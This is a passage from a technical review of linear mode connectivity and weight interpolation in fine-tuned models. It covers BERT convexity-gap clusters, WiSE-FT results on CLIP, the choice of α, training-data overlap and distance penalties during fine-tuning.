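| DomainNet clipart | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 237 | 255 |

The X-ray results make it less likely that distance alone explains the barriers between networks trained from scratch. On the DomainNet data, these networks are about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones. On the X-ray data, they were only about a quarter farther apart, yet only they had a barrier between them. The table also shows that two fine-tuned networks are about as far from each other as each is from θ0, so they share a basin without being at nearly the same point.

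Neyshabur and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare what the networks had learned. CKA scores how similar two networks' outputs are at a given layer, from 0 to 1. On the X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer, while two networks trained from scratch scored below 0.05 at every layer.

They report that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but the evidence for this is more mixed. On clipart, two fine-tuned networks disagreed (exactly one was correct) on 1,203 test images, while two networks trained from scratch disagreed on 1,631. But the networks trained from scratch were also much less accurate (58% against 74%), which gave them more chances to disagree. Of the images that at least one network in the pair got wrong, the fine-tuned pair disagreed on 28% and the pair trained from scratch on 23%. On the X-rays, the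 fine-tuned pair disagreed less by both measures for all five conditions.

Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex set of weights, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Inside the basin, the loss or error may differ from its mean by at most ε on average, and just outside the edge it must be at least 2ε above the mean. This definition is stricter than the absence of a barrier, because it also requires the error to rise at the edge. For the two networks fine-tuned on real photographs, the mean test error in the basin was 21.1% and ε was 0.38 percentage points. For quickdraw, the figures were 32.9% and 0.34 points. Pairs trained from scratch didn't fit in one basin for any reasonable ε.

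Networks fine-tuned on different styles of image were also connected. Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between a network fine-tuned on quickdraw and one fine-tuned on real photographs, then tested the interpolated networks on clipart, which neither original network had seen during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between the two networks. The same happened for other combinations of the three styles, so a basin can contain models fine-tuned on different but related datasets. Model Ratatouille, a later averaging method, relies on such connections.

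Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from earlier checkpoints of the ImageNet run. Accuracy on quickdraw stopped improving after checkpoint 10, while accuracy on real photographs and clipart kept rising until checkpoint 60. They suggest that pretraining enters its final basin partway through, and that fine-tuning can start at any point after that without losing accuracy. This fits what Frankle and colleagues found, but it is an inference from accuracy after fine-tuning. A direct test would measure the barriers between networks fine-tuned from different checkpoints.

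### BERT models that fall into separate clusters

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights. They studied 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

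Many models take a shortcut on MNLI and answer "yes" whenever the second sentence repeats the words of the first. HANS is a diagnostic dataset in which such shortcuts fail, and its HANS-LO subset (for "lexical overlap") tests this one. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", although the two sentences share nearly all their words. A model with high accuracy on negative examples like this relies less on the shortcut.

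Juneja and colleagues interpolated linearly between the five best and five worst models on HANS-LO. Models within each group were connected to one another, but the loss on MNLI's validation data rose to a barrier between a good model and a bad one. The HANS-LO loss had no matching peak between them.

To group all 100 models, they used a stricter measure than the barrier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier between any two points p and q on the line from θ1 to θ2:

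CG(θ1, θ2) = max over p, q on the line of B(p, q).

Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are 0.60, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60. The loss never rises above 0.60, the height of the straight line between the endpoint losses, so the barrier is zero. But the loss rises from 0.20 at the second point to 0.40 at the third, then falls back to 0.20 at the fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.20. The barrier does not reflect this rise because both endpoints have a higher loss than every point between them.

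For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at 11 points on the line between them, using 512 validation examples. They then grouped the models by spectral clustering, using the convexity gap as the distance between each pair. The MNLI models formed two clusters, the smaller with 12 models. They repeated the analysis with 100 models fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 fine-tuned to recognize grammatical sentences (CoLA). The OOD test for QQP was PAWS-QQP, in which reordered words can change the meaning of a question. For CoLA, it was a set of sentences from other linguistics papers.

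| Test data | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| HANS-LO (OOD) | accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP (ID) | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP (OOD) | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA (ID) | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA (OOD) | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

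The last column divides the difference between the cluster means by the standard deviation within the larger cluster.

The clusters differ by half a point in accuracy on MNLI and by more than 20 points on HANS-LO, although even the better cluster misclassifies most HANS-LO examples. On PAWS-QQP the difference is only about one point of F1. On CoLA, 47 of the 48 models were connected. The remaining model, which forms its own cluster, has the best OOD score, but one model is too few to support a general conclusion.

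A model's position relative to the two MNLI clusters predicted its HANS-LO accuracy much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. The correlation had a magnitude of about 0.65 when Juneja and colleagues used 256 examples per pair, and higher with 512. Clusters based on the plain barrier gave a correlation of 0.49. Clusters based on ordinary distance in weight space were also strongly predictive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the barrier or the distance between the models matters more.

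ID accuracy also differed between the clusters, so the smaller cluster may simply contain worse models. Juneja and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for MNLI. All 12 models in the smaller cluster were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS-LO, but the best of them was only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. The smaller cluster also did better than the larger one on another part of HANS, which tests a shortcut based on sentence structure. The models in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they can't use a shortcut that requires grammar.

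These arguments are weaker for QQP, where the clusters differ far more clearly in ID score than in OOD score. Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters. They also measured ID accuracy and the convexity gap on the same validation data, which could exaggerate the connection between them. The gap still predicted HANS-LO accuracy when they computed it from the training loss.

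Longer fine-tuning didn't merge the clusters. On QQP, some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster as training went on, while models well inside either cluster moved closer to that cluster's centre.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues (2022) examined a similar link in image classifiers that rely on different input cues, such as the object itself or a feature that tends to appear with it. They call two models mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input, and argue that models without a linear connection use different mechanisms. They also showed that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model's reliance on a misleading cue in place, so models that share a basin can keep harmful mechanisms from pretraining as well as useful ones.

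### Learning rate, output layer and task

The clearest evidence on why fine-tuned models end up in different basins concerns the learning rate. *Model soups* mapped two CLIP models fine-tuned with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶ and found them in the same basin. When the smaller rate was replaced with 3·10⁻⁴, the error rose along the line between the models, forming a barrier. Both runs started from the same output layer, so differences in its initialization cannot explain the barrier. With the AdamW optimizer, barriers appeared at learning rates of about 10⁻⁴ and above.

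Pruned networks trained from scratch show a similar effect. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a network's weights after training, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. With a learning rate of 0.1, the pruned ResNet-20 was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. With a rate of 0.01, or a long warm-up that raised the rate gradually, the pruned networks lost no notable accuracy, even though they kept half as many weights as the one trained at 0.1. Pruned networks reached full accuracy only when separate runs from the same starting weights were connected, so the gentler schedules must have produced connected runs from the beginning.

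A high learning rate may also explain some failures of averaging in text models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base 32 times on CoLA, with learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The best model had a Matthews correlation of 59.1, where 100 is perfect, but the average of all 32 scored 0.0, no better than guessing. On SST-2, a larger set of film reviews, the average lost only 2.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the wide range of settings may be the cause, while Juneja and colleagues point to barriers between clusters. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and a few failed runs could also spoil an average of 32 models.

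The evidence on new output layers is less direct. When a randomly initialized output layer is trained along with the rest of the network, its early errors push the pretrained weights in directions that depend on the random seed. Juneja and colleagues first trained the output layer alone, then the whole network. The convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear clusters disappeared, though one slight outlier remained. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, which has no separate basins, so every run should begin the second stage from nearly the same point.

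The CoLA models are also evidence that the initial output layer affects whether fine-tuned models are connected. All 48 started with the same output layer and differed only in data order, and 47 were connected. Juneja and colleagues caution that this could be chance. A random output layer is not enough by itself to separate models, because the networks of Neyshabur and colleagues also had one and stayed connected.

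A task's distance from the pretraining data seems to matter less than one might expect. Networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays or quick drawings were connected, although these images look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. The amount of pretraining may matter more. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did much better on HANS-LO than BERT models and formed no clear clusters, even though the gaps between individual models were about as large.

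They also suggest that image classifiers may be less prone to forming separate clusters because they can perform well by combining local textures and curves, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on its whole structure. None of the experiments above tests this idea.

When averaging more than two models, checking each pair isn't enough, because a set of models can be connected pair by pair and still have a poor average. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three models from the same cluster and found that it could be low along the edges of the triangle but somewhat higher in the middle.

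### Reordering neurons

Some barriers arise only because two networks list the same neurons in a different order. For example, a network with one input x that adds the outputs of two hidden ReLU neurons, with input weights 1 and −1, computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is the absolute value of x. Swapping the weights to −1 and 1 gives the same function. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes both input weights 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x and the barrier is high.

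A real layer has hundreds of neurons that can be reordered in this way if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Nothing makes networks with different random starting weights arrive at the same order. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026), linear connections commonly appear when two models share an early part of training or when one model's neurons have been reordered to match the other's. In earlier work on matching neurons, reordering almost removed the barrier between some independently trained networks.

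Models fine-tuned from the same θ0 begin with their neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to change it, so reordering the neurons is less useful here. Juneja and colleagues applied a matching method to the attention heads of their BERT models, and the best match it found left every neuron in place. The method doesn't try every order, but the result suggests that the BERT clusters reflect real differences between the models.

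If two models share θ0, a barrier between them is some evidence that they work differently. If they had separate random starts, the barrier could come entirely from differences in the order of their neurons.

### Curved paths in contrastive and generative models

Most work on connectivity has used classifiers, but Yao and colleagues looked for low-loss paths in two other kinds of model. The first, NanoCLIP, is a small model with separate image and text encoders, trained like CLIP to match images with captions. The second, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For each kind, they trained two models from different random seeds and built a curved path between them.

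They moved some of the layers a short distance towards the target model and rescaled their weights, because mixing independently trained weights makes them less spread out. They then trained the network until its loss was low again or it reached a limit on training rounds, and repeated both steps. They moved more layers over time, in an order based on how data flow through the network. Building one path took 59 hours for DDPM and 77 for NanoCLIP on a single graphics card.

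On the NanoCLIP path, the training loss never rose above 0.09 and the training accuracy never fell below 95%. On the path found by AutoNEB, an older method that bends a straight line into a path, the loss rose as high as 6.69 and the accuracy fell as low as 5%. For DDPM, the highest training loss was 0.03 on the new path and 0.17 on AutoNEB's, but the highest test losses were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18.

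These results extend curved connections to new kinds of models, but they don't show that averaging the models works, since an average lies on the straight line between them. The models were also trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned, so the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues remain more relevant to fine-tuned CLIP models.

Models along a path of low training loss can still differ in other ways. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 points on the DDPM path. Images from the middle of the path generally had a worse Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, than images from the ends, although the training loss was about the same. Juneja and colleagues found something similar for BERT when they joined a model that did well on HANS-LO to one that did badly. The MNLI loss was nearly constant along the curve between the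 two models, but the HANS-LO loss rose to a peak.

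## Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Zero-shot CLIP (θ0) does well on sketches and other shifted images, while fine-tuned CLIP (θ1) does well on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues tested models on the line between θ0 and θ1 and found that some beat both endpoints on both kinds of data. They named this interpolation method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning".

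### The three steps of WiSE-FT

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the target data in the usual way. This turns θ0 into θ1.
2. Interpolate every weight: θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1. A weight that is 0.20 in θ0 and 0.28 in θ1 becomes 0.24 at α = 0.5.
3. Choose α, either by testing several values or by taking the default of 0.5.

Only the first step involves training. Trying another α takes one more evaluation, and the finished model runs as fast as either original model.

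Fine-tuning has to start from a working output layer, which CLIP's caption vectors provide. If the output layer were initialized randomly, the model's predictions at α = 0 would be random, and every interpolated model would contain part of that random layer.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the final layer, from W0 to W1. The image encoder g is then the same at both ends, and the class scores of the interpolated model are

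g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W0 + αW1] = (1 − α) g(x)ᵀW0 + α g(x)ᵀW1.

The right-hand side is an output ensemble, which runs the two models separately and averages their scores. In this case the two methods give identical predictions. The equality holds for class scores but not for probabilities, because converting scores into probabilities is non-linear.

It also fails once more than one layer changes. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁w₂x, with θ0 = (1, 1) and θ1 = (3, 2). For x = 1, the two models output 1 and 6, which average to 3.5, but the averaged weights (2, 1.5) give an output of 3. For any α, the two results differ by α(1 − α) times the product of the changes in the two weights, here 0.25 · 2 · 1 = 0.5. A deep network multiplies many layers together with non-linear steps between them, so its averaged weights are not guaranteed to give sensible outputs.

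Morelli and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar a fine-tuned CLIP encoder's image representations were to those of the zero-shot model. The fine-tuned encoder scored 0.40. Averaging the two encoders' representations gave 0.67, and averaging their weights gave 0.83, so the weight average stays considerably closer to the pretrained model. Averaging the outputs of the two full networks also improves accuracy under distribution shift, but it takes twice the computation for every image.

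### Accuracy along the line

The table gives the accuracy (%) of the large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, at five points on the line after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Test set | α = 0 (zero-shot) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
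| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5, the interpolated model is 8.3 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift and 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues tested α in steps of 0.05, and every value from 0.45 to 0.75 beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on average across the shifts. When they fine-tuned only the final layer, α = 0.5 gave 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, so fine-tuning the whole network before interpolating worked better on both.

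Effective robustness recovers less than accuracy does. On ImageNet-V2, fine-tuning cut effective robustness from about 5.8 points to roughly zero, and interpolating at α = 0.5 brings it back to about 1.8 points. The interpolated model is more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model, but much of that gain comes from its higher accuracy on ImageNet.

Wortsman and colleagues summarize the curves in two observations. The first is that, on ImageNet and all five shifts,

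Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α) Acc(θ0) + α Acc(θ1) for every α from 0 to 1.

Using θ1 for a random fraction α of the images and θ0 for the rest achieves the right-hand side without interpolating. On ImageNet-A, picking one of the two models at random with equal probability for each image would score about 71.6%, while the interpolated model at α = 0.5 scores 79.9%. In the terms of the previous section, the error barrier between θ0 and θ1 is zero on each of these datasets.

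The second observation is that on each dataset some intermediate α gives higher accuracy than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned weights. This doesn't follow from the first observation, which would also hold if accuracy changed at a steady rate between the two. Both observations are empirical, and the explanations proposed for them need separate treatment.

Fine-tuning more gently did not give the same result. Using the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped training early, and penalized distance from θ0. None of these matched the best models on the interpolation curve. Only an exponential moving average did, which keeps a running average μ of the weights during training:

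μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t.

If the average starts at θ0, then after T steps it still contains θ0 with a coefficient of β^T. It is therefore an interpolation between θ0 and a weighted average of the weights visited during fine-tuning, with α = 1 − β^T. For example, α is about 0.63 when β = 0.9999 and T = 10,000.

### Other shifts and other pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues also tested α = 0.5 on six shifts unrelated to the five above. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets collected by repeating the process used for the CIFAR-10 test set. Two other test sets consist of video frames, and for these they fine-tuned only the final layer. The last two are FMoW, which contains satellite images, and iWildCam, which contains wildlife images.

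| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| FMoW (worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

Interpolation improves out-of-distribution performance over the fine-tuned model in every case, and in-distribution performance falls by at most 0.3 points. The largest gain is 23.2 points on YTBB-Robust, although the interpolated model is still 6 points worse there than the pretrained model. On the CIFAR, satellite and wildlife data, the interpolated model outperforms both the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

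Interpolating with α = 0.5 also improved accuracy on test sets without distribution shift. It raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and six other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car images.

The method also works on models other than CLIP. ALIGN and BASIC resemble CLIP but were pretrained on different data. ViT-H/14 is an ordinary classifier pretrained on JFT. Wortsman and colleagues built a zero-shot ImageNet classifier for it by matching 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy on the five shifts.

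| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

The halfway point always beats the fine-tuned model under shift, but it sometimes lowers accuracy on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ALIGN loses 1.9 points on ImageNet and ViT-H/14 loses 2.5. For ViT-H/14, α = 0.8 is a better compromise, with a gain of 2.2 points under shift and almost no loss on ImageNet. For BASIC-L, the zero-shot model is so good that the halfway point falls slightly below it under shift, and the best values of α are between 0.1 and 0.2.

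### Why each dataset has its own best α

For the large CLIP model, accuracy is highest at α = 0.6 to 0.7 on ImageNet, 0.5 on ImageNet-V2, 0.35 and 0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, and 0.2 to 0.3 on ImageNet-R. The best model tends to be closer to the pretrained weights θ0 when the test set is less like the fine-tuning data.

A toy example with one loss curve per dataset shows how this makes α hard to choose. Suppose that along the line from θ0 to θ1 the losses are

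L_ID(α) = (α − 0.9)² and L_OOD(α) = 2(α − 0.4)².

| α | ID loss | OOD loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The sum is smallest where its slope is zero: 2(α − 0.9) + 4(α − 0.4) = 0, so 6α = 3.4 and α ≈ 0.57, where the sum is about 0.17. Fine-tuning ends at α = 1, slightly past the ID minimum at 0.9 and far past the OOD minimum at 0.4. Moving back a little from θ1 therefore lowers both losses, as it does for CLIP. Moving further back, from 0.9 to 0.4, lowers OOD loss but raises ID loss.

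Someone with only ID data can measure only the first curve and would pick α = 0.9. The OOD loss there is 0.5, which is 25 times its value at α = 0.5. They couldn't detect this from the ID curve, which would look the same if the OOD minimum were at 0.1 or 0.8. With OOD data they could measure the second curve too, but the best α would still depend on how much each loss matters. Doubling the weight on the OOD loss moves the best α from 0.57 to 0.5.

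Less accuracy is lost in practice, because CLIP's accuracy curves are fairly flat near their peaks. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy gives a value between 0.6 and 0.7, where mean accuracy under shift is 1.4 to 2.5 points below its maximum of 77.4%. At the default of 0.5, it is only half a point below. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this default when nothing is known about the shift, and leave finding the best α for a given target to future work.

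The best α also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With the final layer fine-tuned on one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one, and small values of α worked best. With more images per class, the best α moved towards 1.

*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) describes an image-text model for finding clothes and products, made by interpolating between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Its developers tried ten values of the interpolation weight α on their evaluation benchmarks and kept the one that maximized the smallest lead over two baseline models across all the benchmarks. They argue that choosing a single number on a fixed line carries little risk of overfitting. That is reasonable for those benchmarks, but the scores can't show how well the same α would work under a distribution shift that none of the benchmarks contains.

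### Interpolating a single layer

Fine-tuning can also change only one layer, so that the displacement θ1 − θ0 is zero everywhere else. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) call interpolation after single-layer fine-tuning "1-layer interpolation" in *Edit at your own risk*. If that layer is the last one, the method is the output ensemble described above. With cross-entropy, the fine-tuning loss is then convex along the line, so no barrier can occur. This guarantee does not hold for an earlier layer, because non-linear steps follow it.

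They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on three tasks that the zero-shot model does badly: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and judging distances in driving scenes (KITTI). They then measured how much of its original ability the model kept on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage). Wortsman and colleagues studied a different question, because they fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, whereas these three tasks are unrelated to the ImageNet test sets. Accuracy on ImageNet-C generally fell all the way from θ0 to θ1.

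On MNIST and SVHN, interpolating the whole network gave the best trade-off between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on ImageNet, but on KITTI, changing a single late layer did better. For all three tasks, changing some individual layers preserved more ImageNet-C accuracy than interpolating the whole network. This held at every value of α that Brown and colleagues measured for KITTI, but only near α = 1 for MNIST and SVHN. Changing other layers preserved less. Changing fewer weights therefore doesn't reliably preserve robustness, and the right layer to change depends on the task. For SVHN, early layers worked better than late ones.

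### When the pretrained model is weak

WiSE-FT needs a θ0 that can already do the task to some extent, but how well is less clear, and the results on iWildCam conflict. In the 2021 experiments, interpolation raised the OOD score on iWildCam by 6.2 points, although the zero-shot model scored only 15.5. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also tested interpolation with α = 0.5. Interpolation improved every fine-tuning method on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made the same methods worse on iWildCam.

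Morelli and colleagues report a similar failure with CLIP ViT-B/16. On the shifted iWildCam test set, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6, the best α (0.8) scored 33.1, and α = 0.5 scored 30.8. These scores can't all come from the same interpolation line. The model at α = 1 is the fine-tuned model, so the best α can't do worse than fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, as it does here. They took the fine-tuning result from earlier work, and their own fine-tuned model was presumably weaker. The drop from α = 0.8 to 0.5 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the borrowed result. Moving further towards a poor θ0 lowered both the ID and OOD scores. On FMoW, the best α was 0.9, which raised the OOD score from 40.2 to 42.1. α = 0.5 is therefore a risky default when θ0 is weak, and values near 1 are safer.

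Interpolation also can't give a model an ability that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models lack. When Chopra and colleagues tested it on CLIP ViT-B/16, it raised mean accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R from 60.4% to 66.6%, above the zero-shot model's 62.6%. But on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network, the zero-shot, fine-tuned and interpolated models all scored essentially zero.

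Results on entirely different classes are mixed. Morelli and colleagues took models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10 without further training. Fine-tuning had lowered mean accuracy from 86.7% to 83.1%, and interpolation brought it back to 86.5%. Chopra and colleagues ran a similar test on eight datasets, where the interpolated model averaged 68.7%, below the fine-tuned model's 71.5%.

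Results were more favourable on a newer and much larger model. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) interpolated with α = 0.5 after fine-tuning DFN5B H/14-378, a CLIP-type model, on the 200 bird species of the CUB-200 dataset. This raised the main score on a held-out bird dataset from 71.6 to 82.3 for one fine-tuned version and from 76.0 to 82.0 for another, without lowering either version's score on CUB-200. The model's knowledge of other birds was evidently still recoverable after fine-tuning.

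The 2021 method remains competitive on the standard ImageNet shifts. Morelli and colleagues compared it with five later fine-tuning methods, including their own, on CLIP ViT-B/16. It averaged 64.4% accuracy over four shifts, within 0.2 points of the best, but its ImageNet accuracy of 81.7% was 1.4 points below the highest.

### Whether CLIP had already seen the shifts

Interpolation recovers abilities that θ0 had before fine-tuning. If CLIP is good at sketches because its pretraining data contained many of them, then ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data but not for the pretraining data. The gains would then show that interpolation restores what the model had learned from examples, which is a weaker result than generalizing to a kind of image it had never seen.

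*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) tested part of this objection by retraining CLIP. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training data, so the study used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data, correctly classifying 35% of those without a close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

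Researchers tested how much of CLIP's advantage comes from near-copies of test images in its training data. They removed duplicates within LAION, added the ImageNet training set, and trained a baseline CLIP ViT-B/32. For each test image, they then found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one, and retrained the model. The remaining training data were therefore no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. Deleting 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, and deleting 5.7 million lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so near-copies explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

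Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), a group that included several of the same researchers, replied in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that deleting near-copies leaves most other sketches and paintings in place. A model can still learn what sketches look like from a sketch of a different object. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, and applied them to the training set from which the 2023 experiment had removed the images closest to all six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions.

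They then built LAION-Natural, a dataset of 57 million web images filtered to include only natural ones. CLIP models trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from training on images in that style.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared CLIP models trained on controlled mixtures of image styles. Models trained on diverse styles generalized better to styles missing from their training data than models trained on natural images alone. CLIP's robustness to sketches thus seems to come partly from sketches in its training data and partly from the variety of the rest of that data.

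For WiSE-FT, the objection applies mainly to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A contain natural photographs, and when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION images most similar to either dataset, accuracy changed by less than 1% in relative terms. Yet of the five shifts, ImageNet-A shows the largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning, from 65.4% to 79.9% at α = 0.5. Overlap also can't explain why interpolated models beat zero-shot CLIP, because both have the same pretraining data.

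## Keeping fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

Results from several methods that limit the displacement θ1 − θ0 during training show that an interpolated model's better OOD accuracy comes only partly from being closer to θ0. With α = 0.5, the interpolated model lies half as far from θ0 as the fine-tuned model θ1. If distance were the full explanation, any method that shortened the displacement by the same amount should preserve robustness equally well.

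### A penalty on distance

The simplest method adds a penalty on the squared distance from θ0 to the fine-tuning loss:

L(θ) = L_ID(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖².

Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine proposed it for fine-tuning in 2018 under the name L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, apply the penalty in a slightly simplified form. An ordinary training step with learning rate η first gives the weights θ̃, and a second step then pulls them back:

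θ ← θ̃ − λη(θ̃ − θ0).

This rule moves each weight a small fraction, λη, of the way back towards θ0. With λη = 0.01, a weight that started at 0.20 and has reached 0.28 moves back to 0.2792. If θ0 were zero, the rule would be ordinary weight decay.

The penalty gives different weights from interpolating once at the end. Suppose that in one direction the ID loss has curvature h and a minimum at distance z from θ0. Minimizing ½h(s − z)² + ½λs² over the displacement s gives s = hz/(h + λ). With λ = 1, a direction of curvature 9 keeps 90% of its displacement, while a direction of curvature 0.1 keeps only 9%. Interpolation with α = 0.5 keeps half of the displacement in both directions. The penalty therefore preserves more of the change in directions where the ID loss is more sharply curved, whether or not that change harms OOD accuracy.

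Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights helps in some settings. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the penalty on Living-17 in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). The OOD images in Living-17 show different species of the same 17 kinds of animal. The penalty raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.0% and left ID accuracy at 97.1%. Tian, Huang and Kira found a much larger gain in a segmentation task, where the network labels every pixel. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 44.0% to 56.7% on images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. The ID score also rose by 7 points, so ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline there. The penalty helped much less on CLIP's vision transformers.

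### A learned radius for each layer

A hard limit on distance replaces the penalty with a ball around θ0. Whenever the weights leave the ball, projection moves them back to its surface:

θ̃ = θ0 + min(1, γ/‖θ − θ0‖) · (θ − θ0),

where γ is the radius. For a layer with displacement (3, 4), of length 5, a radius of 2 gives (1.2, 1.6). This equals interpolation with α = 0.4 for that layer.

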